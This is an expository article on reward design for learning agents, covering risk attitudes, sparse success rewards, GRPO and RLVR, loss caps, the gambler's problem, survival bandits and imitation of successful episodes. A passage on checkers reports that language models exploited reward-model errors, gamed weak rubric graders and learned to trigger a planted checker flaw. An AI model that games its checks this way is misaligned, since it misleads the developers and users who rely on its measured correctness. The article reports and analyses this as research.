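# Reward design for sparse success signals and risk-sensitive objectives in learning agents

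## Rewards, returns and attitudes to risk

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, gets better at a task by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. The agent acts on an environment, such as a board game, a warehouse or a person with a question. At each step it observes something, acts and receives a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, and the return is the total reward over an episode. For a language model, an episode is often a single written answer, the policy is the model itself, and the actions are the tokens (words or fragments of words) that it writes one after another.

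The standard aim is a high return on average. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the value of a policy as the expected sum of its rewards, which for an episode of T steps comes to

E[G], where G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

and the best policy is the one with the largest value. (Many treatments also shrink later rewards by a discount factor slightly below one.) Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, separates two jobs here: prediction, which estimates the expected return of a fixed policy, and control, which searches for the policy that maximises it.

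The standard aim rests on the reward hypothesis, a conjecture by the computer scientist Richard Sutton that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of some reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out what conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it outright. One reason to doubt that every goal meets them is that an average discards much of the information about how returns vary. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give an example in which one policy reliably earns 5 and another earns 11 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. The second policy has the higher mean, 5.5, so an agent that maximises expected reward chooses it, though many designers would prefer the reliable 5.

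### Risk-neutral about what?

The usual measure of how widely returns scatter is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

Var(G) = E[(G − E[G])²]

The certain 5 has a variance of zero. The gamble's two outcomes each lie 5.5 from the mean, so its variance is 30.25. An agent that maximises E[G] ignores this difference and is called risk-neutral because it ranks gambles by their mean alone.

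Economists usually describe attitudes to risk through a utility function U, which gives each amount of money x a worth U(x). A person then ranks gambles by their average utility, E[U(X)]. If U is concave, as U(x) = √x is, every extra pound adds less than the one before, so a win counts for less than a loss of the same size and the gamble is worth less than its mean. A convex function such as U(x) = x² has the opposite effect. The certainty equivalent converts the result back into money. It is the sure amount exactly as good as the gamble:

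CE = U⁻¹(E[U(X)])

A certainty equivalent below the mean marks a risk-averse attitude, and one above the mean a risk-seeking attitude.

Now suppose that the 5 and the 11 are pounds, and that the designer gives the agent a reward computed from the pounds it earns. The learning algorithm stays the same and always picks the option with the higher mean reward.

| Reward for earning £x | Mean reward, £5 for certain | Mean reward, gamble | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Choice |
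|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 5 | 5.5 | £5.50 | gamble |
| √x | 2.24 | 1.66 | £2.75 | £5 for certain |
| x² | 25 | 60.5 | £7.78 | gamble |

With the square-root reward, the agent would choose any sure sum above £2.75 over the gamble. With the squared reward, it would turn down a certain £7 to take the gamble. Yet in all three rows the agent is risk-neutral in units of reward. It appears cautious or bold about money because of the shape of the function from money to reward, without any added term for risk. A description of an agent as "risk-neutral" therefore needs to specify which quantity it is neutral about. A pass mark that gives a reward of 1 for reaching £10 and 0 for anything less is also a nonlinear function of money, and under it the certain £5 earns no reward.

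Bending the reward has limits because the curve has to apply to the total, while most reinforcement learning gives rewards step by step. Two payments of £4, each rewarded with its square root, give a return of 4, whereas the square root of the £8 total is 2.83. Skalse and Abate show that a reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot in general rank every policy in the same order as a curved function of the return. Some reward can always make one chosen deterministic policy the best, but training rarely finds the very best policy, so the order of the others matters. The problem disappears when the whole reward arrives at the end and the agent can observe its running total, because the designer can then apply the curve to the final figure.

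### Why designers reward success alone

An outcome-only reward arrives at the end of an episode and depends only on whether the task succeeded. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, describe the typical case as +1 if the agent reaches a specified goal and zero otherwise. Such a reward is sparse, meaning it is zero almost everywhere, and if successes are rare, most episodes provide no signal at all. Learning is slow because an agent that has never reached the goal cannot tell which of its failures came closest. More frequent rewards are not necessarily better. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues point out that a reward of −1 in every state other than the goal is dense but still gives no hint of how to reach the goal.

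Most outcome-only rewards for language models come from two kinds of checker. In mathematics, the model puts its final answer in an agreed place, such as a box, and a program compares it with a key. In programming, a test suite runs the submitted code on prepared inputs and checks the outputs against the expected ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used both to train its reasoning models. Because the answer checker compares only final answers, a slip in the last line of a long derivation gets the same zero as a wild guess. Similarly, a test suite scored all-or-nothing gives a program that fails one test the same reward as a program that fails every test.

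Designers accept this loss of information partly because they can recognise a correct answer without knowing how to reach it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, adds that a program always gives the same answer the same score, takes almost no compute and needs no second model. The guide recommends making tasks checkable by program wherever possible, but concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way.

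The other reason is that partial credit is easy to game. A bonus for getting closer to the goal contains the designer's guess about how to solve the problem, and an agent that maximises the sum of bonus and goal reward may settle on behaviour that nobody wanted. Learned reward models, which are networks trained to predict human judgements, can also be gamed. DeepSeek kept them out of its reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit the reward models' errors during large-scale training. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an openly published set of language models, reports that on school mathematics the checker's verdict alone worked better than the verdict plus a reward model's score. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that many systems round their rewards to 0 or 1 to make them harder to game.

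It is less clear how much of the danger comes from partial credit itself. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined training in which a language model awards credit criterion by criterion. With the small model GPT-4o-mini as grader, the training reward rose sharply, but scores from a panel of reference graders improved much less. With a stronger grader, the two scores stayed close together. This suggests that a weak grader causes much of the damage that people attribute to partial credit.

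Mathematics also suits outcome-only rewards. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) observes that a wrong step usually spoils the final answer, so rewarding correct answers indirectly rewards sound working. It expects this link to be weaker in other fields. The link can fail even in mathematics, and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) names false positives, where flawed working reaches the correct answer, as the main weakness of final-answer checking. In the policy-compliance tasks of *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), where the reasons matter as much as the decision, an outcome-only checker did no better than chance at ranking a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one.

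A reward that is harder to game can still be gamed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker errors. Rule-based mathematics checkers almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they recognise only 86 to 93% of right ones, often because of notation. Test suites tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed. In Gupta and Joshi's view, what matters most for training is whether the model can learn to trigger the error. In one controlled arithmetic experiment they review, researchers planted a checker flaw triggered by the word "python". Accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% using a checker without the flaw. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin,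 2026) derives the conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls.

### From a score to a change in behaviour

Most of the language-model work uses policy-gradient methods. The trainer runs the current policy, scores the episodes, and adjusts the policy's parameters to make the actions in high-scoring episodes more probable. The same score can be good on a hard task and bad on an easy one, so the trainer subtracts a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected score. The difference is called the advantage. Actions become more likely if their advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

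An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to supply the baseline, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, to avoid that expense. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each one with the rest:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

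The standard deviation here is the square root of the variance of the rewards in the group. With an outcome-only reward, every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so the tokens in a sound first step are penalized as much as those in a bad last step.

DeepSeek-R1's training used groups of 16 answers. At that size, with rewards of 0 and 1, the formula gives each right answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1 if eight are right. If only one is right, it gets +3.87 and the other fifteen get −0.26 each. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. If all sixteen answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens often on hard problems.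 A model that solves a question once in a hundred tries will get all sixteen answers wrong about 85% of the time. The wrong answers in a group all receive the same advantage, however badly wrong they are.

Tulu 3 named this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its reward was 10 for a verifiably correct answer and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The 8-billion-parameter model improved modestly, from 84.3 to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. DeepSeek reported a much larger gain with GRPO, from 15.6 to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Most results on reward design for language models now come from RLVR. Few of these rewards are strictly outcome-only. Tulu 3 also deducted 10 for answers that ran on without ending, and DeepSeek added a reward for correct formatting.

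### Risk, ignorance and noise

The word "variance" appears often in this literature, and it does not always refer to risk. The gamble on £11 helps distinguish three things that people often confuse.

Suppose a fair coin decides the gamble and the agent knows the coin is fair. The remaining randomness is in the world, so more experience will not reduce it. The agent can only accept it or take the certain £5.

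If the coin is instead a trick coin, equally likely to have two winning faces or two losing ones, the first toss has the same possible payoffs, odds and variance (30.25) as before. But the uncertainty now comes from the agent not knowing which coin it has, and a single toss settles that. If there is a second round, the agent can bet again on a winning coin or take the sure £5 against a losing one, which makes that round worth £8 on average instead of £5.50. This kind of uncertainty can be a reason to try something, whereas a dislike of risk would be a reason to avoid it.

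Sampling noise comes from the training procedure. If the trainer estimates the average payoff of the fair-coin gamble from 16 tosses, the typical error is about £1.40, nearly three times the gamble's true advantage of 50p over the certain £5. An update based on that estimate may well push the policy the wrong way. With 1,600 tosses the error falls to about 14p, but the gamble is just as risky. Baselines reduce this noise without changing which policy is best. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping, a well-known way of adding intermediate rewards, can make individual updates noisier even though it leaves the expected policy-gradient update unchanged.

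When a language model attempts a mathematics problem with a fixed answer, and a rule-based checker always returns the same verdict for a given response, the environment adds no randomness. The return still varies between attempts because the model samples its words at random, and this variation counts towards the variance of the return just as randomness in the environment would. From here on, "variance" alone means the variance of the return, which measures how much the total reward differs between episodes when the policy stays fixed.

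## How ignoring losses makes bad bets pay

Suppose an agent can choose between a safe action that always yields 1 and a gamble that yields +3 with probability 0.4 and −3 with probability 0.6. The gamble's mean payoff is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.6, so an agent that maximises its average payoff takes the safe action. The table shows what happens when the designer changes only the rule that turns payoffs into rewards.

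| Reward rule | Mean reward, safe action | Mean reward, gamble | Choice | Win probability above which the agent gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full payoff | 1 | −0.6 | safe action | 2/3 |
| The payoff, with losses counted as zero | 1 | 1.2 | gamble | 1/3 |
| 1 for reaching 3, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.4 | gamble | 0 |

Under the second rule, the gamble's wins still contribute 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and its losses contribute nothing, so the size of the loss doesn't matter. If the gamble lost 300 instead of 3, its true mean would be −178.8, but the agent would still value it at 1.2.

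The third rule also gives the safe action a reward of zero, the same as a loss, because the action's payoff of 1 is less than 3. The agent will therefore take any gamble that has some chance of reaching 3, even one in a million.

More training does not correct either mistake. Suppose a policy-gradient learner scores episodes by the second rule and currently picks each action half the time. Its average reward, used as the baseline, is 1.1. A safe episode then has an advantage of −0.1, a winning gamble +1.9 and a losing gamble −1.1. The gamble's average advantage is 0.4 × 1.9 − 0.6 × 1.1 = +0.1, so on average the updates make gambling more likely. Training on more episodes reduces the sampling noise, which makes the shift towards gambling more reliable.

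The two faulty rules distort the choice in different ways. Counting losses as zero replaces a payoff x with max(x, 0), which is convex, like the squared reward in the previous section, and so makes the agent favour gambles. The rule with a target is a step function, which is neither convex nor concave. It encourages gambling when the safe action pays less than the target and discourages it when the safe action meets the target. If the safe action paid 3, for example, the agent would turn down a 99% chance of 100, because winning would earn no extra reward and the remaining 1% could lose it the reward it already had.

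### When someone else pays the losses

Economists encountered the convex version of this problem in company finance. Shareholders have limited liability, so if a firm fails, they lose only what they invested and the lenders bear the remaining losses. Suppose a firm owes 80 and can choose between a project that returns 100 for certain and one that returns 160 or 40 with equal probability, which also averages 100. After the debt is paid, the shareholders keep 20 from the safe project and either 80 or 0 from the risky one, an average of 40. The lenders get 80 from the safe project but an average of only 60 from the risky one, so the shareholders' extra 20 comes entirely from the lenders.

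Jensen and Meckling (1976) make this argument in general form in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*. They treat a share in an indebted firm as a call option, which is a right to buy something later at a fixed price. In effect, the owner can buy the firm back from the lenders by repaying the debt, and will do so only if the firm turns out to be worth more than the debt. An option gains value as the outcome becomes more variable, because its holder benefits from a good outcome and can decline to buy after a bad one. Jensen and Meckling compare two projects of equal total value and different variance, and show that an owner who has already borrowed gains by switching to the more variable one. Their extreme case is an entrepreneur who invests $10,000 and borrows $100 million, which they liken to playing poker with borrowed money.

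Lenders who foresee the switch to the risky project will protect themselves by paying only what the debt is worth under that project, so the owner bears the cost at the outset. A reward that counts losses as zero includes no corresponding penalty for risk-taking unless the designer adds one.

The parallel with company pay needs care, because the share options that boards often give managers don't always make them bolder. Most people are risk-averse, and a convex pay scheme has to outweigh that. Take a manager whose utility is the square root of her pay. She can choose a certain share price of 100 or a gamble that makes it 160 or 60 with equal probability. If she owns one share, the certain price gives her a utility of 10 and the gamble an average of 10.2, so she gambles. If she holds an option to buy a share at 50, her pay is 50 for certain, or 110 or 10 with the gamble. Her utilities are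 now 7.07 and 6.83, so she chooses the certain price. The option has value in every outcome here, so it doesn't protect her from a bad result, and it removes the first 50 of pay that had cushioned her.

Shareholders may themselves want convex pay. Yu and Zhang, in *How Important Are Risk-Taking Incentives in Executive Compensation?*, model shareholders who need a risk-averse chief executive to work harder and take more risk. The best contract in their model protects the executive from losses when results are bad, and its pay is convex for middling results and concave for good ones. Calibrated on data for 1,707 chief executives, the model explained actual contracts much better than one without risk-taking incentives.

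A standard learning agent does not have this caution. As the previous section explained, it is risk-neutral in units of reward, so a reward that is convex in the outcome leads it to favour risk. A scheme that would make a cautious manager behave sensibly could therefore make the agent reckless.

A learning algorithm can also underweight losses even when the reward is accurate. Broekens and Baarslag (2014), in *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error*, simulated agents that learn from the temporal-difference error, the gap between the value an agent had predicted and the value implied by what happened next. One kind of agent weighted outcomes by their true probabilities, another was optimistic about its own future actions, and a third was optimistic about the outcomes of those actions, as if it controlled them. In a gambling task, only the third kind gambled persistently.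 It kept overweighting good outcomes, so repeated losses never lowered its estimate of the gamble's value to the correct level. The study was meant to model human gamblers, but it also shows anyone debugging an agent that a reckless policy can come from the learning algorithm rather than a faulty reward.

### Playing for a target

The gambler's problem clearly shows how a target can distort decisions. It is an exercise in the chapter *Dynamic Programming* of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. A gambler bets on a sequence of coin flips, staking any whole number of dollars up to what he has. He wins the amount of his stake on heads and loses it on tails. The game ends when he reaches $100 or has nothing left. If the reward is 1 for reaching $100 and 0 for everything else, the value of holding a given sum is the probability of reaching $100 from there.

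If the coin is against the gambler, so that each bet wins with a probability below one half, he maximises his chance of reaching the target by always staking everything he has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved this result about the strategy, called bold play, and Schweinsberg (2018) states it in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*.

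American roulette has 38 pockets, 18 of them red, so an even-money bet on red wins with probability p = 18/38, or 47.4%. A gambler with $50 who plays boldly for $100 makes a single bet, so his chance of success is also 47.4%.

Now suppose he bets $1 at a time. Let V(s) be his chance of reaching $100 when he holds s dollars, and let q = 1 − p. After the next spin he has either one dollar more or one dollar less, so

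V(s) = p V(s + 1) + q V(s − 1)

Rearranged, this becomes

V(s + 1) − V(s) = r [V(s) − V(s − 1)], where r = q/p = 20/18

Each extra dollar therefore adds 1.11 times as much to his chances as the dollar before it. Since V(0) = 0 and V(100) = 1, adding up the steps gives

V(s) = (1 − rˢ) / (1 − r¹⁰⁰)

*Gambler's Ruin Bandit Problem* (Akbarzadeh and Tekin, 2016) proves the same formula for a general target. For s = 50, it simplifies to 1/(1 + r⁵⁰). Since r⁵⁰ is about 194, the chance of success is about 0.5%.

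| Strategy, starting with $50 | Chance of reaching $100 | Average money at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Don't play | 0% | $50.00 |
| One bet of $50 | 47.4% | $47.37 |
| Bets of $10 | 37.1% | $37.13 |
| Bets of $1 | 0.5% | $0.51 |

The casino keeps an average of 5.3 cents of every dollar staked. The bold gambler stakes $50 once. The gambler who bets a dollar at a time makes about 940 bets on average before the game ends, so he stakes about $940 in total. Among people who insist on playing until they win or go broke, the bold gambler therefore loses less money on average and also succeeds more often.

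Walking away with $50 beats every betting strategy on money, but the reward gives it a value of zero. This is the same mistake as in the opening bet, where the third rule gave the safe action no credit.

A gambler seeking a target prefers high variance only when the odds are against him. He then wants as few bets as possible, but with the same reward and favourable odds he wants many, so that they can average out. If he could win on 20 of the 38 pockets, the same formula would give a 99.5% chance of success with $1 bets, against 52.6% with a single $50 bet. Schweinsberg notes that betting the minimum every time is the best strategy in a favourable game with whole-dollar stakes.

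A table limit can also make bold play worse than a smaller stake. Suppose the limit is $30, the target is $100, and a gambler with $49 loses his next bet. If he staked the full $30, three wins in a row would then take him from $19 to $38, $68 and $98, so he would need a fourth. If he staked $29, three wins would take him from $20 to $40, $70 and $100. When wins are rare enough, needing one fewer win makes the smaller stake better. Bold play remains best if the limit is the target divided by a whole number of 3 or more. But Schweinsberg proves that if the limit is an irrational fraction of the target, then at any unfavourable odds there are sums of money from which a slightly smaller stake does better.

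The exact value function is irregular. Under bold play without a limit, a gambler who holds a fraction f of the target must first double his money if f is at most one half, so V(f) = p V(2f). Above one half, he either reaches the target on the next bet or falls back to 2f − 1, so V(f) = p + q V(2f − 1). On the roulette wheel, this gives a 22.4% chance of success from $25 and 72.3% from $75. The first equation also makes the left half of the graph a copy of the whole, scaled to half the width and p times the height, so the graph contains endlessly smaller copies of itself.

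In *The Gambler's Problem and Beyond* (2020), Wang and colleagues derived the exact formula for the value function, for both whole-dollar and continuous stakes. They proved that in the continuous case the function is a fractal, which is not smooth on any interval and has a derivative that is either zero or infinite. A learner that represents values with a smooth curve can therefore only approximate it. Even when the learner knows everything about the game, a reward as simple as "1 for reaching $100" can produce a value function that is hard to learn accurately.

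### Deadlines and the fear of ruin

When a target is combined with a deadline, how much risk the agent takes depends on its situation. If the agent faces the bet from the start of this section for three rounds, and earns a reward of 1 for finishing with a total of at least 3, it takes the safe action every time and succeeds for certain. With only two rounds, and the same reward and odds, two safe actions give a total of 2 and earn nothing, so the best plan is one safe action and one gamble, which succeeds 40% of the time.

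A lower limit has effects of its own. Researchers study these effects with bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022) gives the agent a starting budget that rises and falls with its rewards, and makes it stop playing as soon as the budget reaches zero. That event is called ruin. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, use a version of this set-up to ask how an agent with no built-in attitude to risk would behave. Their agent knows the odds and plans perfectly over a fixed number of rounds. After each reward R its budget b changes to

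b + max(−b, R)

so the agent can lose what it has but can never owe anything. The value of having budget b at round t is then

vₜ(b) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′ | b) vₜ₊₁(b′)

where the sum runs over the positive budgets b′ that the action might lead to. The first term is the limited liability of a shareholder, except that the cap on losses moves: the less the agent has, the less it can lose. This term favours gambling. The second term is the value of still being in the game, and it favours caution.

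Which term matters more depends on the budget and the number of rounds left. An agent with enough money to cover the worst possible losses in all remaining rounds can ignore ruin, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that it takes the action with the highest mean. An agent with a small budget and many rounds left will give up reward for a safer action if that action improves its chance of survival enough. An agent with a small budget and few rounds left has little future to protect, so it picks the action with the best upside, however bad the downside. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this last behaviour risk-seeking, but note that their term differs from the usual one, which is based on the curvature of a utility function, and in units of its capped reward the agent is still maximising a plain average.

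The main example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction, and the user ends the conversation when it runs out. A satisfied user is worth 10 points, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. The assistant can ask a vague question, which always leaves the user neutral. It can also give a moderate answer, which satisfies the user 90% of the time and dissatisfies them otherwise, or a very detailed answer, which satisfies them 95% of the time and makes them very dissatisfied otherwise. The true mean scores are 1, 7 and 4.5, so the moderate answer is best. But with a budget of 10 and one round left, no loss can exceed 10, so the means become 1, 8 and 9 and the assistant gives the very detailed answer.

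In a long conversation, the same assistant avoids risk. Starting from a budget of 10, it can ask eleven vague questions in a row, which raises the budget to 21 without risk but earns about 66 points less on average than eleven moderate answers. Or it can give two detailed answers, which raise the budget to 30 if both succeed but end the conversation 9.75% of the time. That chance of losing all later points outweighs the 66 points once roughly 100 rounds are left. This rough estimate ignores the risk of ruin later on, but it fits the policies that Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed, in which the assistant stops giving the risky answer somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

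Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested whether five language models, none newer than 2025, would work this out in a small version of the problem. The player starts with $1 and in each round takes either a sure $1 or a fair coin flip that wins or loses $10. With ten rounds to play, every model chose the sure dollar first. With three rounds, the three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the coin flip when they had room to think and the sure dollar when told to think briefly. The two models without extended reasoning also chose the sure dollar.

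The researchers present this as an illustration, without statistics. It is weak evidence about the models' risk preferences, because the researchers instructed them to maximise expected returns, and choosing the coin does that. If a player who goes broke owes nothing, starting with the coin yields an average of $6.88 at the end, compared with $6.50 for starting with the sure dollar. The test does suggest that a model needs a certain amount of reasoning to identify a cap on its losses, so better reasoning could make this kind of gambling more common.

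### Why a bigger penalty may not help

In this model, punishing the bad outcome harder does not help. If the designer lowers the reward for a very dissatisfied user from −100 to −1,000, an assistant with a budget of 10 still cannot lose more than 10, so its choice stays the same.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose raising the reward for a different outcome. They prove that a designer can steer the agent away from a bad outcome if some other action leads only to outcomes that the dangerous action never produces. In the assistant example, the vague question is such an action, because it always leaves the user neutral and the detailed answer never does. A bonus of more than 8 points for a neutral user would raise the vague question's score above the detailed answer's 9, but the assistant would then ask vague questions when it could have helped. A bonus for satisfied users cannot make the assistant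 choose the moderate answer instead, because the detailed answer satisfies users slightly more often and so gains slightly more from the bonus.

Their other proposal is to have the agent plan further ahead, so that its own future becomes worth protecting. The smaller the safe action's survival advantage, the more extra rounds the agent must plan for. Longer planning also takes more computation, and a horizon long enough to stop the gambling can cause the timid behaviour described above.

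Veroutis and Godin (2024), in *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods*, address ruin more directly. Their agent estimates the unknown odds by resampling the rewards it has already observed. Its objective balances expected total reward against an explicit aversion to ruin, and the agent did better than earlier methods in their simulations. The aversion term discourages ruin even in the last round, when survival no longer benefits the agent. But a term based only on the probability of ruin penalizes small and enormous overdrafts equally, so it helps most when ruins are about equally bad.

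The cap on losses often comes only from how the reward is defined, though all these remedies treat it as a fixed property of the agent. A designer who can measure the damage after a conversation ends can subtract all of it from the return, including the part beyond the budget. In the final round the assistant would then compare 1, 7 and 4.5 and give the moderate answer. Harsher penalties failed above because the cap stayed in place, so the first thing to check is whether the agent's return counts large losses in full.

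### When success really is all that matters

Outcome-only reward is sometimes the right choice. Suppose the gambler owes $100 tonight, and arriving with $99 is as bad as arriving with nothing. Then he should maximise his chance of reaching $100. Walking away with $50 is no longer safe, and the single bold bet is the right decision.

The general argument is short. Let every success be worth S and every failure F, with S greater than F. A policy that succeeds with probability P has an average worth of

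P × S + (1 − P) × F = F + (S − F) × P

The policy with the highest probability of success, P, also has the highest average worth, however much more success is worth than failure. Maximizing a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure therefore selects the right policy, and adding a penalty for variance could only lead to a worse choice.

In a less artificial case, Akbarzadeh and Tekin consider patients in intensive care, where each case ends in discharge or death and the reward is 1 for discharge. At each point the doctor can continue a conservative treatment, which moves the patient one step up or down a scale of health, or operate, which leads immediately to discharge or death. They prove that, unless the operation is certain to succeed, it can be the best choice only on the last step before death. Suppose the scale runs from 0 (death) to 5 (discharge), conservative treatment is equally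 likely to move the patient up or down, and surgery succeeds 30% of the time. On step 1, conservative treatment alone would save 20% of patients, so surgery is better. On step 2, continuing the treatment and operating only if the patient falls to step 1 saves 47.5%, so it is better to wait. A reward for success alone therefore leads to a policy of operating only on the sickest patients, for whom the risk is worth taking.

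For the reward to go wrong, one of two things has to be true. Either some failures cost more than others, or there is a safe option that is better than failing and the reward treats it as a failure. Both can be read off a single formula. If success is worth S, a failed attempt costs L, and the safe option is worth A, then attempting the task is worthwhile only when the chance of success exceeds

(A + L) / (S + L)

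The opening bet has S = 3, A = 1 and L = 3, so its threshold is 2/3. Setting L to zero lowers the threshold to 1/3, and setting A to zero as well lowers it to 0. The two faulty rules are equivalent to using these false values. When the safe option is just as bad as a failed attempt (A = −L), the correct threshold is 0, so the success-only rule is right.

When a language model answers questions, the safe option is often to abstain. A scoring rule that gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know" sets A and L to zero. Successes can also differ in how much harm the agent causes along the way, which the final result does not show.

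Whether all failures do about the same harm depends on where the agent works as well as on its task. A coding agent that practises in a disposable copy of a system can fail in many ways with nearly the same harm, so test results may be the only reward it needs. On a live system, one failed attempt may leave a program unchanged while another deletes customer records. The same reward gives both failures a zero, so a policy that was correct in the disposable copy can become a bad bet on the live system.

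## What is learned by imitating only successful episodes

Some training methods run the current policy many times, discard the failed episodes, and train the policy to predict the action taken at each step of the successful ones. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calls this success conditioning. The training step is supervised learning, and for a language model it is the same next-token prediction used in pretraining. The trainer therefore needs no baseline, advantages or second network.

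Imitating only successful episodes goes by several names. Developers of language models call it rejection sampling when they generate many answers, reject the poor ones and fine-tune the model on the rest. STaR (2022) applies it to reasoning. The model writes out its working, and the trainer keeps the working that ended in a correct answer. In goal-conditioned learning, the policy receives a goal as an extra input, and an episode that reached some place serves as an example of how to get there. A Decision Transformer, which uses the same kind of network as language models, receives a target return instead. It learns to predict the next action from the history so far and the return that the episode eventually earned. An operator then enters a high return and carries out the actions it predicts.

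### Reweighting actions by their success rate

Suppose 1,000 episodes pass through the same state and 300 of them succeed. The policy chose action a in 200 of the 1,000, and 120 of those succeeded. Action a therefore accounts for 20% of all the episodes but 40% of the successful ones, so a policy that imitates the successes will choose it twice as often. Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

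Here π₀ is the old policy and π₊ is the new one. Q(s, a) is the chance of success after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the old policy's overall chance of success from that state. In the example, Q is 60% and V is 30%, so the new policy is twice as likely to take action a.

The formula has no term for how badly an episode failed. It also limits how much one round can change the policy. If the policy already succeeds half the time, no action's probability can more than double. An action that the old policy never tried stays at zero probability, and two actions with the same success rate keep the same relative probabilities.

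### Lucky episodes as bad examples

A successful episode may contain a bad decision that happened to turn out well. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built a small gambling environment to show what happens when a policy imitates such episodes. The agent chooses once among three actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. A policy that chose at random collected 100,000 steps of data.

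Among the episodes with a return of exactly 1, two-thirds came from the safe action and one-third from one of the gambles. Because the data contains equal numbers of each action, that gamble must pay 1 half the time. Its mean return is −2.5, so the rest of the time it must lose 6 on average. A Decision Transformer asked for a return of 1 never sees those losses, because they belong to episodes with a different return. It copies the proportions among the winners, and its expected return is

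(1/3) × (−2.5) + (2/3) × 1 = −0.17

This calculation assumes unlimited data, so collecting more would not help. When Paster and colleagues trained the model, its best average return was −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.24 across three training runs, which is consistent with the prediction. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which estimates the average return of each action and errs on the low side, earned the maximum of 1.0.

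Paster and colleagues also proved which goals this kind of imitation can reach every time. They call a goal consistently achievable if the policy trained on it never misses it. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a goal has this property exactly when

P(next state | history) = P(next state | history, goal reached)

for every history of states and actions. In other words, learning that the episode reached its goal must give no extra information about how the environment behaved. A return of 1 fails this test because it reveals that the gamble, if the agent took it, paid off. An earlier version of the theorem looked only at the current state and action. Other researchers found a counterexample, and the corrected theorem requires the whole history and a policy that remembers it.

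Their fix, ESPER, replaces each episode's return with an average over similar episodes. One network assigns episodes to clusters, and another predicts what the environment will do next from the history and the cluster label. Training adjusts the clusters to make this prediction harder, which removes information about luck from the labels. It also adjusts them so that the labels help predict the agent's own actions. ESPER then computes the average return in each cluster and trains a policy to imitate episodes given that average. In the gambling environment, a good clustering groups episodes by action, so even the gamble's lucky wins are labeled with its average return of −2.5, and only the safe action is labeled 1. ESPER earned a return of 1.0 in this environment.

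ESPER also did best in a shortened version of the sliding-tile game 2048, where the reward is 1 for making a 128 tile and 0 otherwise. It succeeded in 81% of games, compared with 70% for CQL and 57% for return conditioning. Return conditioning did no better with 5 million steps of data than with 5% of them. However, ESPER requires learning a decent model of the environment and using adversarial training that is sensitive to its settings. These extra steps are unnecessary in a deterministic environment, because a sequence of actions that worked once will work again.

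### Why conditioning on real success is safe

Russo, however, concludes that the new policy's success rate is never lower than the old policy's, even in a random environment, as long as success is a yes-or-no outcome and the new policy matches the formula exactly.

The proof is short for a single decision. The new policy chooses each action with probability π₀(a) × Q(a) / V, and that action then succeeds with probability Q(a). Adding up over the actions gives

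new success rate = Σ π₀(a) Q(a)² / V = V + Var(Q) / V

where Var(Q) is the variance of the success rates across actions, weighted by how often the old policy chose them. A variance cannot be negative, so the success rate cannot fall. Dividing the gain by V gives the relative improvement, Var(Q) / V², which Russo calls action-influence. It measures how much the choice of action affects the chance of success.

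Action-influence can be tiny. In Russo's example, one arm succeeds with probability 0.495, the other with probability 0.505, and the old policy picks each half the time. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of choosing them to 0.495 and 0.505, respectively. This raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the gain from always choosing the better arm. If the agent kept gathering fresh episodes and conditioning exactly on success, it would need about 230 rounds to choose the better arm 99% of the time.

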